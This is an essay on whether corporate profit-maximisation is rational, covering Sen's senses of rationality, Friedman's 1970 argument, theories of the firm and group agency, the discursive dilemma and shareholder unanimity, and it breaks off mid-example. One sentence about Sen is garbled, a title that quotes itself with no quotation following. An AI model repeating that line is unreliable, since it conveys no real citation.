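# Whether corporate profit-maximisation is rational: an organisation's interests and its members' interests

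## What is being claimed when a company's profit-seeking is called rational?

A company here means a business corporation, a legal body distinct from the people who own, run and staff it. Economics textbooks usually model a company as maximising profit. In ordinary talk, people also call a company rational for putting profit first, even when its conduct harms outsiders or some of its own people. Some say this to defend the company, since nobody should blame it for doing the sensible thing, while others are complaining that nobody should expect anything better. Both groups rely on the word "rational", which has several meanings, and on a picture of the company that often leaves out the people in it.

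### Who is in a company, and who receives the profit

The members of a company are its shareholders, directors, managers and employees. Shareholders own the shares and choose the board, directly or indirectly. The board oversees management, hires the senior executives and approves their pay. The executives run daily operations, and the employees under them work for wages.

Profit is revenue minus cost, and it goes to the shareholders as dividends or through a rise in the value of their shares. The economist Nelson (2010), in *Does Profit-Seeking Rule Out Love?*, stresses that executives' pay is one of the costs. When an owner runs her own shop, her pay and her profit are nearly the same money, but in a large company with publicly traded shares, an extra million for the chief executive is a million less for the shareholders. Nelson takes the very large pay packages of recent decades as strong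 evidence that companies do not pursue profit single-mindedly. Some of these packages may not show this, because a board might sincerely believe that talent costs that much. That explanation is less plausible for packages that boards granted after poor performance.

John Paul Rollert, in Chicago Booth's *Forget Maximizing Profit. Let’s Be Merely Profitable*, traces this worry to Adam Smith, who doubted that managers of other people's money would watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners looking after their own. Economists now call this the agency problem, which is the difficulty of getting people to serve the interests of those they act for.

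### Profit, market value and shareholder welfare

When returns come later, profit means their present market value minus the cost of producing them. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a plant that will bring in $121 million in two years. If investors can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, the $121 million is worth $100 million today, so the plant yields no profit in the economist's sense, though the company's accounts will eventually show a gain of $21 million.

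Market value is what the company's shares would sell for. It tends to follow expected profit because a share is a claim on that profit, so people often treat "maximising profit" and "maximising value to shareholders" as the same instruction. Shareholder welfare is how well the company's conduct satisfies everything its shareholders care about, including money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) ask why a person who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would not want her company to do the same. If she would want that, a policy that lowers the share price can still leave her better satisfied.

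Making a profit is also different from making the largest possible profit. Nelson accepts that companies generally try to make profits, among other goals. She disputes the stronger belief that a company must reject any proposal that costs even one dollar of profit, however much good it would do. Rollert finds that his business students hold something like that belief, and he answers that executives seldom have to choose between raising profit and going bankrupt. A company that earns $40 million when it could have earned $45 million is still in business. So the need to survive does not by itself establish a need to maximise profit, unless competition is so severe that a company earning less than it could would fail.

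### Four things "rational" may mean

Someone who calls a company's pursuit of profit rational may mean that the company chooses effective means to an end it already has. This is instrumental rationality. For a company that aims at profit, it is rational to close a hopeless loss-making branch rather than keep it open out of habit. A charitable hospital has a different aim, so it would be irrational for it to shut its busiest wards to build up a surplus it had no use for. By this standard, it is nearly a tautology that a company whose end is maximum profit does well to maximise profit, but the standard does not give a company any reason to have that end.

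A second meaning is coherence, the fit of an agent's beliefs, preferences and intentions with one another. A board that judges a mine unsafe, believes unsafe mines should close, and votes to keep this one open is incoherent, whatever its aim. Much economic theory requires little more than coherence of a rational individual. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Sen (1977) describes an observer who sees a person choose x when y was available and records a preference for x over y. The person's "utility" is then just a number that the observer assigns, higher for the preferred option. Under these definitions, anyone who chooses consistently will appear to be maximising utility, and Sen remarks that this applies to both the single-minded egoist and the "raving altruist". It would also apply to a company that gave away half its earnings every year on a steady rule, so coherence does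 not favour profit over other aims.

People may instead mean that the end is one there is good reason to pursue. Sen later took this demanding view himself. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* quotes *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*

In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen describes rationality as the discipline of subjecting one's objectives and values, as well as one's actions, to "reasoned scrutiny". By this standard, anyone who calls profit-maximisation rational has to explain why maximum profit is worth wanting. Since money is mostly useful for getting other things, the explanation will usually depend on what the profit does for somebody.

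Finally, people may mean that the company's conduct serves its members. Anyone who claims this needs to specify which members it serves and in what respect. A wage cut may enrich shareholders at employees' expense, and a policy may raise shareholders' dividends while harming other things they care about.

Profit-seeking can be rational in some of these senses but not in others. In an invented case, a paper mill has 100 shareholders with equal holdings, all of whom live downstream of it. The law allows the mill to release its waste untreated, which saves $1 million a year, or $10,000 for each shareholder. The dirty water costs each of them $30,000 a year in spoiled wells and lower house prices. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and that no price reflects. If the mill's end is profit, releasing the waste is an effective means to it, and a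 board that has always put profit first is coherent in continuing to do so. Yet every shareholder ends up $20,000 a year worse off. If the mill fitted a filter, it would not maximise profit, but it would serve its owners better. It is hard to see what good reason the mill could have for maximising profit when the people who receive that profit would pay to end the policy that produces it.

### Why rationality is not self-interest

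Many people also assume that a rational agent is self-interested, meaning that it is concerned with its own good. Economists have often built this assumption into their models. Sen opens by quoting Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth thought the people around him were mostly "impure" egoists, who did not act only from self-interest. But he thought the assumption was close enough to the truth in war and contract, and contract covers most of what companies do.

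Sen replies that Edgeworth had argued only that people do not behave as utilitarians, who give everyone's happiness equal weight. That does not leave egoism as the only alternative. Groups such as families, friends, local communities and social classes lie between oneself and everybody, and Sen places business ethics in the same middle ground.

Defenders of the assumption can use the definitions of preference and utility described above to say that whatever a person consistently chooses is in her interest. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". It makes the assumption very hard to refute, but the assumption then no longer supports a conclusion about profit, since even a person who gives everything away counts as self-interested. If self-interest instead means concern for one's own welfare, the assumption makes a substantive claim, but a person can have coherent preferences and choose effective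 means to her ends without being self-interested.

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, read Sen's argument as depending on three types of motive: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is present when concern for others directly affects one's own welfare. In Sen's example, you show sympathy if knowing that others are tortured makes you sick, and commitment if you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen regards action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because a person distressed by others' pain may relieve her own distress by helping them. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his remark that commitment, by contrast, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

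Sen first defines commitment as choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than some available alternative. He then widens the definition to include acts that happen to be best for the person doing them, provided that she does not do them for that reason and would have done the same had she expected to lose by it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes from a close reading that a person's reason for a choice makes it committed, whatever effect she expects it to have on her own welfare.

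A plant manager who reports a safety fault may act from sympathy or from commitment. She acts from sympathy if she reports it only because the thought of an injured worker would keep her awake. She acts from commitment if she would sleep well without reporting it but thinks the workers have a right to know, even if the report happens to win her a promotion. Neither motive makes her irrational. She may have chosen an effective way to protect the workers, her choices may be consistent with one another, and she can give a reason for her aim.

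An economist might answer that modern theory already has room for such a manager. Rollert reports that Michael Jensen and William Meckling, two of the main theorists of shareholder value, rejected the model in which people care only about money. In their own model, people also care about honour, the environment and the plight of others, and will give up some of any one good for enough of the others. This is far from narrow selfishness, but it still puts everything on one scale of preference, which is what Sen objects to most. The "rational fool" of his title has a single ranking that has to represent his interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. Sen proposes ranking the rankings, so that a person can prefer one thing and also wish that she preferred another.

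Sen leaves open how much commitment there is in economic life, and his argument about rationality does not depend on the answer. He thinks the amount varies from field to field, and that observed choices alone cannot settle it, since any of the three motives could lead to the same safety report.

### What Friedman said in 1970

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known defence of corporate profit-seeking, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. Elrick and Thies observe that people often reduce it to "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", and that this exact wording appears only once in his writings, as the headline of a magazine article.

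Friedman (1970) argues in *A Friedman doctrine* that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and is responsible for running the business "in accordance with their desires". Those desires, he says, "generally will be to make as much money as possible" within the basic rules of society, by which he means both law and ethical custom. He makes an exception for corporations set up to provide a service, such as a hospital or a school, whose managers should aim at providing that service.

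The executive may also have duties to his family, his church or his conscience, and he may spend his own time and money on them, but Friedman objects to his spending other people's money. He imagines an executive who holds back a price rise to help fight inflation, cuts pollution by more than the company's interests or the law require, or hires the long-term unemployed over better-qualified applicants. Such an executive is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected him to do so and nothing in his training makes him an expert on inflation. Friedman applies this charge only if the executive spends the money differently from how they would have spent it. The manager of the paper mill who fits a filter because all 100 shareholders want one is therefore not taxing them, and by Friedman's own rule he is doing his job.

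Much therefore depends on the word "generally", which is a guess about what owners want, and the article offers no evidence for it. The phrase "ethical custom" is also vague. Hart and Zingales note that Friedman does not elaborate on it, and that shareholders' own social concerns could in principle fall under it. When owners disagree, "their desires" does not identify a single policy. Friedman sides with the shareholders who would lose money, because he thinks campaigners should not make others contribute to causes against their will.

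Friedman's 1970 article does not need the company to want anything. "Only people can have responsibilities," he writes, and he grants a corporation at most artificial ones. He does say that a large employer's spending on amenities in a small town can be justified by the corporation's "own self-interest", because the amenities attract staff and reduce pilferage, but the phrase works as shorthand for the owners' financial interest. (His separate argument of 1953, that competition weeds out companies that fail to maximise profit, does not depend on anyone's desires.) The 1970 article is about what an executive owes to the people who employ him. Someone who cites it to show that the company itself is rational to maximise profit needs a further premise, that a company can have ends.

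## Is a company an agent that can be rational?

A landslide is neither rational nor irrational, because it has no ends or beliefs. If a company has none either, only the people in it can be rational or irrational. Many economists take roughly this view. Some philosophers think a company can have goals and judgments of its own, and they have tried to work out what that would require.

### The company as a bundle of contracts

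Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, call most organisations "legal fictions" that serve as a "nexus", or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. They use "legal fiction" to mean a device that lets the law treat an organisation as though it were an individual. The supplier, the lender, the machinist and the customer each have a contract with the company. They apply the same description to hospitals, universities and cities. A business corporation differs in that people hold claims on whatever money remains after all other payments, and can usually sell those claims without anyone's permission.

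On this view it makes little sense to distinguish what is inside a company from what is outside it. A customer who can return a faulty kettle still has a contract with the company, and so does the engineer who designed the kettle. Jensen and Meckling compare a firm's behaviour to that of a market, where people with conflicting aims reach a balance that none of them planned. They observe that people seldom talk about the wheat market as an individual with motives, but often make that mistake about organisations. They therefore find it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has a social responsibility.

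If a company has no objective, it does not have the objective of maximum profit either, which is as much a problem for defenders of corporate profit-seeking as for its critics. Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling’s definition*, traces how Jensen and Meckling reached this view. The economist Karl Brunner had invited them to give a provocative lecture in the spirit of Friedman's 1970 article. They agreed with Friedman that executives are the agents of the stockholders, but as they worked on the subject they found it increasingly hard to accept profit maximisation as a description of what goes on in companies. Jensen later gave the reason that "firms don't act, only individuals act", and he put the chance that self-interested individuals would all behave as if a single maximiser were in charge at "close to zero". He and Meckling kept the assumption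 that each individual maximises, and used it to study agency costs, the losses that arise when some people act on behalf of others.

The definition also had a political use. According to Gindis, Jensen and Meckling warned business audiences in the late 1970s and early 1980s about activists and politicians who thought they could impose costs on corporations without harming individuals, especially stockholders. The warning is sound whether or not groups can be agents, because people always bear the cost of a fine on a company.

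A blunter version of the denial, common in everyday argument, is that there is no agent called the company, only people with their own preferences. On this view, the chief executive cares about her own pay and position and raises the company's profit when that helps her. People say that the company "wants" things because English has no short alternative.

One reply is that if conflict among parts ruled out agency, there would be no agents at all. A human mind also has parts that conflict, such as the wish to finish a piece of work and the wish to go to bed, and no single part is the person. Pointing out that companies consist of people is therefore not enough to show that they are not agents. One would also have to show that the people are not organised in the right way, and the argument for that depends mostly on the comparison with the wheat market. The comparison is weaker than it looks,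 because a company has a board, a budget and minutes of its meetings, whereas nobody has the job of deciding what the wheat market will do next year.

### What a group needs in order to be an agent

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French built an influential case for corporate agency on a company's internal decision structure, by which he meant a chart of posts and levels of authority together with rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's. A clerk who orders a ship on a whim has made a mistake, but if the clerk's proposal goes through the finance committee and the board approves it under the company's policy, the company has bought a ship, perhaps for reasons that no single director would have given.

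French drew the strong conclusion that a company is a moral person. Axeman, whose thesis examines French's argument and its critics, asks whether people who pass moral judgment on a company might mean the humans who decide for it. Other critics objected that the official chart is a poor guide to how companies decide, since the real decision may happen over lunch and the board may only ratify it. This is a fair objection to relying on charts, but it weakens the general idea less, because an informal procedure is still a procedure if people follow it reliably.

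Agency requires less than moral personhood. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have done most to define what it requires, and Pettit (2023) restates their account in *Five elements of group agency*. On this account, an agent has one or more goals, forms representations of its surroundings, and reliably acts on those representations to achieve its goals. Pettit's example is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright on a table. It detects which bottles are down and adjusts its reach and grip to each bottle's size and position. It may fail in bad light or knock a bottle off the edge, but in normal conditions it succeeds by different means in different circumstances. Pettit does not count a sunflower that turns with the sun as an agent, because it has nothing like this flexibility. He does not require an agent to have speech or consciousness.

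People can act together without forming a group agent. In another of Pettit's examples, strangers on a beach see a child in trouble and form a human chain into the water. They share an aim and carry out a plan. But nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what such helpful people would think of. A company has standing procedures for deciding what to do in many situations, and these procedures outlast the people who follow them. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the company usually has an established way to find another, even if half the purchasing department left last month.

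Pettit thinks humans can sustain a group agent only by intentionally accepting their roles in it, whereas bees maintain a hive by more or less automatic responses. Shareholders accept their roles at the annual meeting, directors in the boardroom and workers on the shop floor. They need not like these roles. A worker who would otherwise starve has no acceptable alternative to the job, but she still knows that she is helping to carry out the company's plans. Her acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee that she shares the company's goals or that they are good for her.

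The members accept a voice, a source of instructions that settles what the group aims at and takes to be true. Thomas Hobbes thought that a single spokesperson could supply it. Pettit agrees that this could work, but notes that the result might be better described as one powerful individual with many helpers. A company under a founder whom nobody can overrule may be close to this. Hobbes also thought that a majority vote could supply the voice, but he overlooked a problem with that method.

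### Three directors and a product launch

A company has three directors, and its policy is to launch a product if and only if it is safe and will sell. The directors vote on whether the product is safe, whether it will sell, and whether to launch it.

| | The product is safe | It will sell | Launch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
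| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Director A thinks the product will not sell, B thinks it is unsafe, and C sees no obstacle. None of them has made a mistake in reasoning. Yet the board has found, by two votes to one each time, that the product is safe, that it will sell, and that the company should not launch it. Together, these findings contradict the company's own policy.

Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges, where a majority may find that the contract was valid, a majority may find that the defendant's conduct broke it, and a majority may still find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can adopt the majority view on each question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

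Their example from business is more extreme. The workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and each of them can afford the loss. Among three workers, one doubts that the danger is serious, one doubts that the guard works and one cannot afford the loss. Each condition has the support of two workers, so a group that reasons from its majority views on the conditions will give up the pay rise, although every member opposes doing so.

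A company that keeps records gets into the same position over time, even if it never votes on several linked questions in one sitting. Its board may find in January that a product is safe and in June that it will sell, and then vote in September on whether to launch it, when the earlier findings already imply an answer. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group which openly pursues purposes will run into the dilemma and will have to deal with it by imposing the discipline of reason on the group's views as a whole.

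### Why a better voting rule does not solve the problem

List and Pettit proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each person's judgments are complete (she takes a side on every question), consistent (she never accepts both a claim and its denial) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from what she already accepts, if it is among the questions at hand). No procedure for turning such individual judgments into group judgments can meet all four of these conditions:

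- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of judgments that members who reason in this way might hold.
- Collective rationality: the group's own judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

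The three directors show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the board accepts a claim depends only on how many directors accept it, and the same number must have the same effect for every claim. "The product is safe", "it will sell" and "do not launch" each have two supporters, so the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the board contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the board must accept "launch", because it has to take a side and has rejected "do not launch". But "launch" implies that the product is safe, which the board has also rejected.

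Raising the threshold from a majority to two-thirds or to unanimity makes no difference, because the argument does not depend on a threshold. A bigger board does not help either. Among seven directors, three may accept everything, one only that the product is safe, one only that it will sell, and two neither. Four directors then believe the product is safe, four believe it will sell, and four oppose the launch. The problem is simpler with an even number of directors, because the board may split equally on the launch and must then accept both "launch" and "do not launch" or reject both.

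The theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's better-known result about combining people's preferences. Later researchers studied which sets of linked questions cause the problem under other conditions. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) worked out for which sets a group can decide proposition by proposition while avoiding outcomes such as rule by a clique or a veto for any single member.

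Averaging directors' probabilities, instead of counting yes and no votes, keeps a board's figures consistent at any one moment, but when news arrives, the company's forecast can depend on whether the board averages before or after revising for it. Hedden's *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* gives numbers that can be applied to a company. One director puts the chance of a successful trial at 25 per cent, and the chance that the trial succeeds and the product is then profitable at 5 per cent. The other director's figures are 75 and 60 per cent. If the trial succeeds and each director revises her own forecast, one puts the chance of a profitable product at 20 per cent and the other at 80, which average to 50. If the board averages the original figures first and then revises the result, it arrives at 65 per cent. Other ways of averaging avoid this fault but have others.

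### How a company can reach a view that most of its directors reject

No procedure can meet all four conditions, so a board has to give up at least one. It could rely on its directors to agree closely enough that the problem never comes up. Discussion before the vote may help, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. The board could let the chief executive decide everything, which is consistent as long as she is, but then the judgment is hers rather than the board's. It could also require unanimity, but then it will often have no view, and a board with no view on the launch has in practice decided not to launch.

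The most usable options give up systematicity by treating some questions differently from others. Under a premise-based procedure, the directors vote only on whether the product is safe and whether it will sell, and the company's policy determines from those votes whether to launch. The company launches, although two of its three directors think it should not. The board can give an outsider reasons that support the decision. One drawback is that the procedure rewards dishonesty. Director A opposes the launch because she believes the product, though safe, will not sell. She can stop the launch by voting that the product is unsafe, which leaves a false finding in the minutes.

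The board could instead vote on the launch alone and keep no official view about safety or sales. That respects the directors' opinions about whether to launch. But if a regulator asks why the company held the product back, the board can cite only the vote count, because the two directors who opposed the launch did so for different reasons.

Pettit describes a more flexible method, the straw-vote procedure. The members vote on each question as it arises and check the result against their earlier votes. If it is consistent with them, they adopt it provisionally. If not, they identify the smallest set of inconsistent votes and discuss which to reverse. In the launch case, the directors could reverse a vote and conclude that the product is unsafe, that it will not sell, or that they should launch it. If they cannot agree on any change, Pettit says, they have failed as a group and may have to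 dissolve. He also describes variants in which a committee checks for consistency, or works out the consistent sets of positions in advance and lets the members choose among them.

All three conclusions have majority support but cannot all be true, so if the company's judgments are to be consistent, at least one must be a judgment that most directors voted against. With more conditions, the company can reach a judgment that every director opposes. Hedden gives a case with three premises that works like the pay sacrifice. Nine directors all oppose a launch, three because they think the product is unsafe, three because they think it will not sell and three because they think it is illegal. Each objection loses by six votes to three, so a board that reasons from its premises launches the product even though no director supports it.

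A company can also hold a view that most of its members reject simply because most of them have no vote. A board of nine, for example, can commit 40,000 employees to a plan that nearly all of them think foolish. The discursive dilemma is more surprising because a group's view can differ from that of most of its members even when they all have an equal say.

### Are these really the company's own judgments?

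A gap between a company's views and its members' views does not by itself prove that the company is an agent. The price of wheat may match nobody's estimate of what wheat is worth, but that does not make the wheat market an agent. The case for calling a company an agent depends on its board's ability to notice conflicts among its own views, resolve them and act on the result. No trader in a market has that job. Jensen and Meckling's comparison of a company to a market therefore seems right about how the pay, prices and ownership stakes around a company come about, but wrong about how a working board makes decisions. Companies vary in how much they work like a market and how much like such a board, and one whose divisions ignore head office may be more like a market than its organisation chart suggests.

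Many philosophers are still unconvinced, and Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, explains why the two sides so often fail to engage with each other's arguments. On most theories of action, an agent acts because of its beliefs, desires or intentions. People who credit companies with these states usually rely on functionalism, the view that having a belief is just being in a state that plays the role of a belief, such as leading one to behave as if something were true. Critics including Manuel Velasquez, Kirk Ludwig and David Rönnegard reject functionalism, often in an endnote. Some of the best-known arguments against functionalism are themselves about groups. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised to copy the interactions of the neurons in one brain, and thought it obvious that the resulting system would not feel pain.

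Silver tries to avoid the dispute. He argues that being sensitive to reasons is what makes something an action, and that while mental states provide this sensitivity in a human being, the members can provide it in a group. Amazon's acquisition of Whole Foods, for example, may have followed from a market strategy, which managers could give as the reason if shareholders asked. Had the strategy been different, the managers would presumably have acted differently. On Silver's account, this can be enough to make the purchase Amazon's action, whether or not Amazon has a mind.

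Opponents have an alternative explanation, which Silver credits to Velasquez and Abraham Roth. Each director may think it best to act as if the company made decisions and stuck to them, perhaps because customers and courts expect it. The directors then keep the company's statements consistent, as a minister's staff may do with the minister's speeches, but all the beliefs involved are the directors' own. A related puzzle is how a group agent begins. If a crowd becomes an agent by deciding to reason as a group, it is hard to say who makes that decision before the agent exists.

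The puzzle about origins looks answerable, since individuals can each agree to follow a procedure before it has produced anything. The other explanation is harder to dismiss, because it predicts the same behaviour. But this dispute matters less than one might expect for judging whether a company is rational, because both sides can accept that a company has official aims and findings, that people act on them, and that they can be consistent or inconsistent. They disagree about whether the company literally believes its findings. People outside the company rely on its official position in either case. As Pettit points out, when the authorised voice declares what a company intends, the declaration makes it so. A company that announces a ten-year warranty therefore cannot plead, as a person who breaks her word can, that it had misread its own mind, and lenders and customers can plan accordingly.

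### Whether coherence is a separate demand

A board that checks its votes for contradictions is working to be coherent. Some philosophers think a perfectly reasonable individual would never need to do this. Niko Kolodny argues that people who believe what their evidence supports, and nothing else, will be coherent as a result. Evidence that justifies believing a bridge is sound cannot also justify believing it is unsound, so anyone who holds both beliefs has already misjudged the evidence. A separate requirement to be consistent therefore adds nothing to the requirement to follow the evidence.

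In "Reasons and Rationality: The Case of Group Agents" (2015), Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit argue that this fails for groups. A group learns about the world through its members, whose beliefs are its "evidence-channels", in a phrase that Hedden quotes. A group that follows its evidence will therefore believe what most of its members believe. The three directors followed the majority on each question when they found the product safe, found that it would sell, and voted against the launch. The group responded to its evidence every time and still contradicted itself, so coherence must be a further requirement on it. Buchak and Pettit think this casts doubt on Kolodny's theory for individuals as well.

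One objection is that groups are not agents, so the case proves nothing about rational agency. Anyone who makes this objection has to explain away the planning and self-correction that made companies look like agents. Another objection is that coherence is a separate requirement for groups but not for persons. This view is consistent, but it gives rationality two standards, and its defenders would have to explain why an agent made of people needs a rule that an agent made of cells does not.

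Hedden prefers to change the account of a group's evidence so that only truths can be evidence. Given the company's policy, "the product is safe", "it will sell" and "do not launch" cannot all be correct, so they cannot all be part of its evidence, however many directors believe them. A company that believed only what true evidence supported would be consistent. Hedden leaves open which truths make up the group's evidence. They might be everything that at least one member has as evidence, or only what all members have, or they might depend on how the group is organised, which is the option he likes best.

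The choice matters in practice. In Hedden's example, someone draws an object from an urn that holds equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. One person learns that the object is black and another learns that it is a cube, so each thinks there is an even chance that it is a black cube. If the group's evidence includes what each of them knows, the group should be certain that it is. Similarly, one engineer at a company might know that a battery swells above 40 degrees, while a colleague in sales knows that most of the orders came from countries that are often hotter than that. Neither would be alarmed alone, so polling them would reveal no danger, even though the company's evidence plainly shows one if it includes what both of them know.

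This is a good objection to polling as a way of finding out the truth, but it is less helpful to a board that has to decide by a deadline. The directors cannot set aside false beliefs unless they know which ones are false, and they cannot tell this from the minutes. They can see that three of their findings conflict, so they know that at least one is wrong, but not which. Hedden separates what a group ought to believe from which procedures it should use, and he answers only the first question.

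Hedden's argument assumes that a given body of evidence supports exactly one attitude to each claim. Philosophers are divided about whether this holds for beliefs, but almost all of them reject it for preferences and intentions, and Hedden grants that his theory is less plausible there. A company may have good enough reason to become a cheap airline and good enough reason to become a luxurious one. Its reasons may not favour either plan, but it would be foolish to buy luxury seats and charge cheap fares. So even if Hedden is right about what companies should believe, coherence still seems to be a separate requirement on their aims, including profit.

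But that demand does not settle what the paper mill should do. A policy of maximum profit implies that the mill should release its waste, which every shareholder rejects. The mill can restore coherence equally well by following the policy or by dropping it, since people who find a conclusion unacceptable may give up a premise.

### Having goals and having a good of one's own

When people say that a company acts in its own interest, they may mean only that it pursues its goals. They may instead mean that things can go well or badly for the company itself, as they can for a person, and that it looks after its own good. The accounts of group agency support the first claim but do not establish the second.

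Pettit's two examples show that a thing can have goals without having a good of its own, and perhaps the reverse, although he uses them for another purpose. The robot that sets bottles upright is an agent with a goal, but it is hard to believe that the robot is better off when the bottles are standing. The sunflower is not an agent, yet it can thrive or wither, and many people would say that water is good for it.

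Whether a company has a good depends on what a good is. If having a good requires experience, most philosophers who believe in group agents would have to say that companies have none, because nearly all of them, Silver reports, agree that groups have no experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel, however, has argued that if materialism is true then some groups are conscious, and Silver has suggested elsewhere that defenders of corporate agency should not rule out the possibility.

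If an agent did well whenever it achieved its goals, a company would have a good, but so would the robot. The claim that a company pursues its own good would then be as empty as the definitional egoism that Sen criticised.

Another possibility is that a company's good lies in surviving and growing, as a sunflower's might. A company can be in good or poor health in something like the way a plant can, with loyal customers and sound finances or with neither. But it is odd to treat survival as good for a company whatever its purposes. Investors may set up a company to build one bridge, pay out the proceeds and close. When it closes on schedule, nothing bad seems to have happened to it. When a company closes early, employees lose their jobs, creditors go unpaid and shareholders are left with worthless shares, but it is not clear that the company suffers a loss beyond theirs.

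Profit is an especially poor measure of a company's own good, because it is usually understood as meant for the shareholders. An executive who says that a wage cut is "good for the company" may mean that it helps the company survive or that it raises shareholders' returns, and the employees who take the cut are entitled to ask which.

Without a good of its own, a company cannot be self-interested in the way a person can. It can still choose effective means to its goals and keep its judgments and plans consistent, so two of the ordinary standards of rationality apply to it. This supplies the premise missing from Friedman's 1970 article, that a company can have goals, but does not show what those goals are. Pettit also counts churches, trade unions and states as group agents, and he includes providing services, producing goods and making "suitable profits" among the aims of corporations. A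 company aims to maximise profit only if the people with authority to set its goals have chosen that aim.

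## When would every shareholder want profit maximised?

Under certain conditions, shareholders who want quite different things will all vote for the plan that makes the company worth most. Economists call this result the Fisher separation theorem, after Irving Fisher, who published it in 1930. This argument for profit-maximisation, unlike Friedman's, does not depend on a guess about what shareholders generally want. Shareholder unanimity means that every shareholder prefers the same plan for the company.

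### Two owners and a bank

Suppose two people each own half of a company. It can carry out a project that costs $100 now and pays $121 in a year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10 per cent. At that rate $121 next year is worth $110 today, so the project makes a profit of $10, or $5 for each owner. One owner is saving for retirement, while the other wants to spend all her money now.

Each owner puts in $50 today and receives $60.50 in a year. The patient owner could have lent his $50 and got back $55, so the project leaves him $5.50 richer next year, which is worth $5 today. The impatient owner borrows $55, uses $50 to pay her half of the cost and spends the remaining $5 today. In a year her $60.50 exactly repays the loan. Both vote for the project.

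The "separation" is between two decisions. The company chooses projects by their present value, and each owner then uses the bank to decide when to spend, so the manager does not need to know how patient either owner is.

If nobody can borrow or lend, the owners disagree about the project. The impatient owner would have to give up $50 of spending today for $60.50 next year, a return of 21 per cent. If she would wait a year only for 30 per cent, she votes against it, while the patient owner, who is content with 5 per cent, votes for it. Expensive credit can have the same effect. If the impatient owner can borrow only at 25 per cent, she can borrow just $48.40 against her $60.50, which is less than her $50 share of the cost.

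Kelsey and Milne (2005), in *Externalities, Monopoly and the Objective Function of the Firm*, state the general conditions under which all shareholders will want a company to maximise its value: the company has no power over prices, there are no externalities between it and its shareholders, and financial markets are complete, which means that people can trade every future risk at some price. Grossman and Stiglitz (1977), in *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, explain why. If prices stay the same, a rise in the company's value enlarges each shareholder's budget, so she can buy everything she could before and more. This gives a shareholder who plans to leave her money to charity the same reason to vote for the more valuable plan as one who wants to spend it on herself.

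The economist Frank Milne pointed out in 1981 that, under these conditions, economists can derive profit-maximisation from the owners' preferences rather than assume it. This gives Friedman's guess a better foundation than greed. But if one of the conditions fails, the same owners with the same preferences may want something else.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem covers only shareholders. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, a survey of fifty years of this research, Zierhut and Hara (2025) point out that unanimity is not a standard of social welfare, because it leaves out people who hold no shares.

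### When the company's conduct reaches its owners directly

The paper mill whose shareholders all live downstream does not meet the condition about externalities, but its shareholders still agree because the dirty water harms them all equally. Kelsey and Milne describe a factory with a smoking chimney, where shareholders disagree. A shareholder who lives nearby wants less production than one who lives further away, though both want less than the amount that maximises profit.

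They agree on the direction because the profit curve is flat at its peak, so a very small cut in output barely reduces profit, while the small reduction in smoke is worth something to everyone who breathes it. Kelsey and Milne prove a general version for what they call the control group, the people who make the company's decisions, whether shareholders, senior managers or both. All its members will want less than the profit-maximising amount of any harm that falls on them, though they can still disagree about how much less.

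Besides pollution, Kelsey and Milne count as externalities the perks managers get from running a company and many people's dislike of investing in companies that support repressive regimes. They do not think pollution is the most important case.

### Owners who are also customers

In the 1970s many economists believed that complete markets were enough to make shareholders unanimous. Zierhut and Hara call this a "folk theorem" and trace it to a confusion about what it means to take prices as given. A shopper takes the price of bread as given when she decides how much to buy, but that price might still change if a large bakery halved its output. If she owns shares in the bakery, a plan that raises her dividend may also raise her grocery bill.

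Suppose a company is the only seller of some product. The price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units it sells, and each unit costs $20 to make. At a price of $60 it sells 40 units and makes $40 on each, for a profit of $1,600, the highest possible. At a price of $20 it sells 80 units and makes no profit.

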